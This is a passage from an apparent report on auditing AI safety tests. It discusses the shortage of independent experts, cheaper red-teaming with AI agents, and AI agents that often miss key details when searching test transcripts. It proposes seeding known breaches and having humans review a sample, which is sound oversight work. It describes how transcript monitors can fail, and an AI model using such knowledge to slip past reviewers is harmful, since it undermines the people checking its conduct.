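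The shortage of qualified people is harder to plan around, because the programme needs several experts who did not work on the original test. Automation can help with cyber tests. SC Media's commentary cites researchers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference who reported that red-teaming with AI agents now costs much less than it used to.

AI agents can also read far more transcripts than people can, but the agents in the Hugging Face review often missed key details, according to Mother Jones. An auditor who uses an agent to search transcripts should first add some with known breaches to the set and count how many of them the agent finds. Scarce human experts can then review the transcripts it flags and a random sample of the rest.
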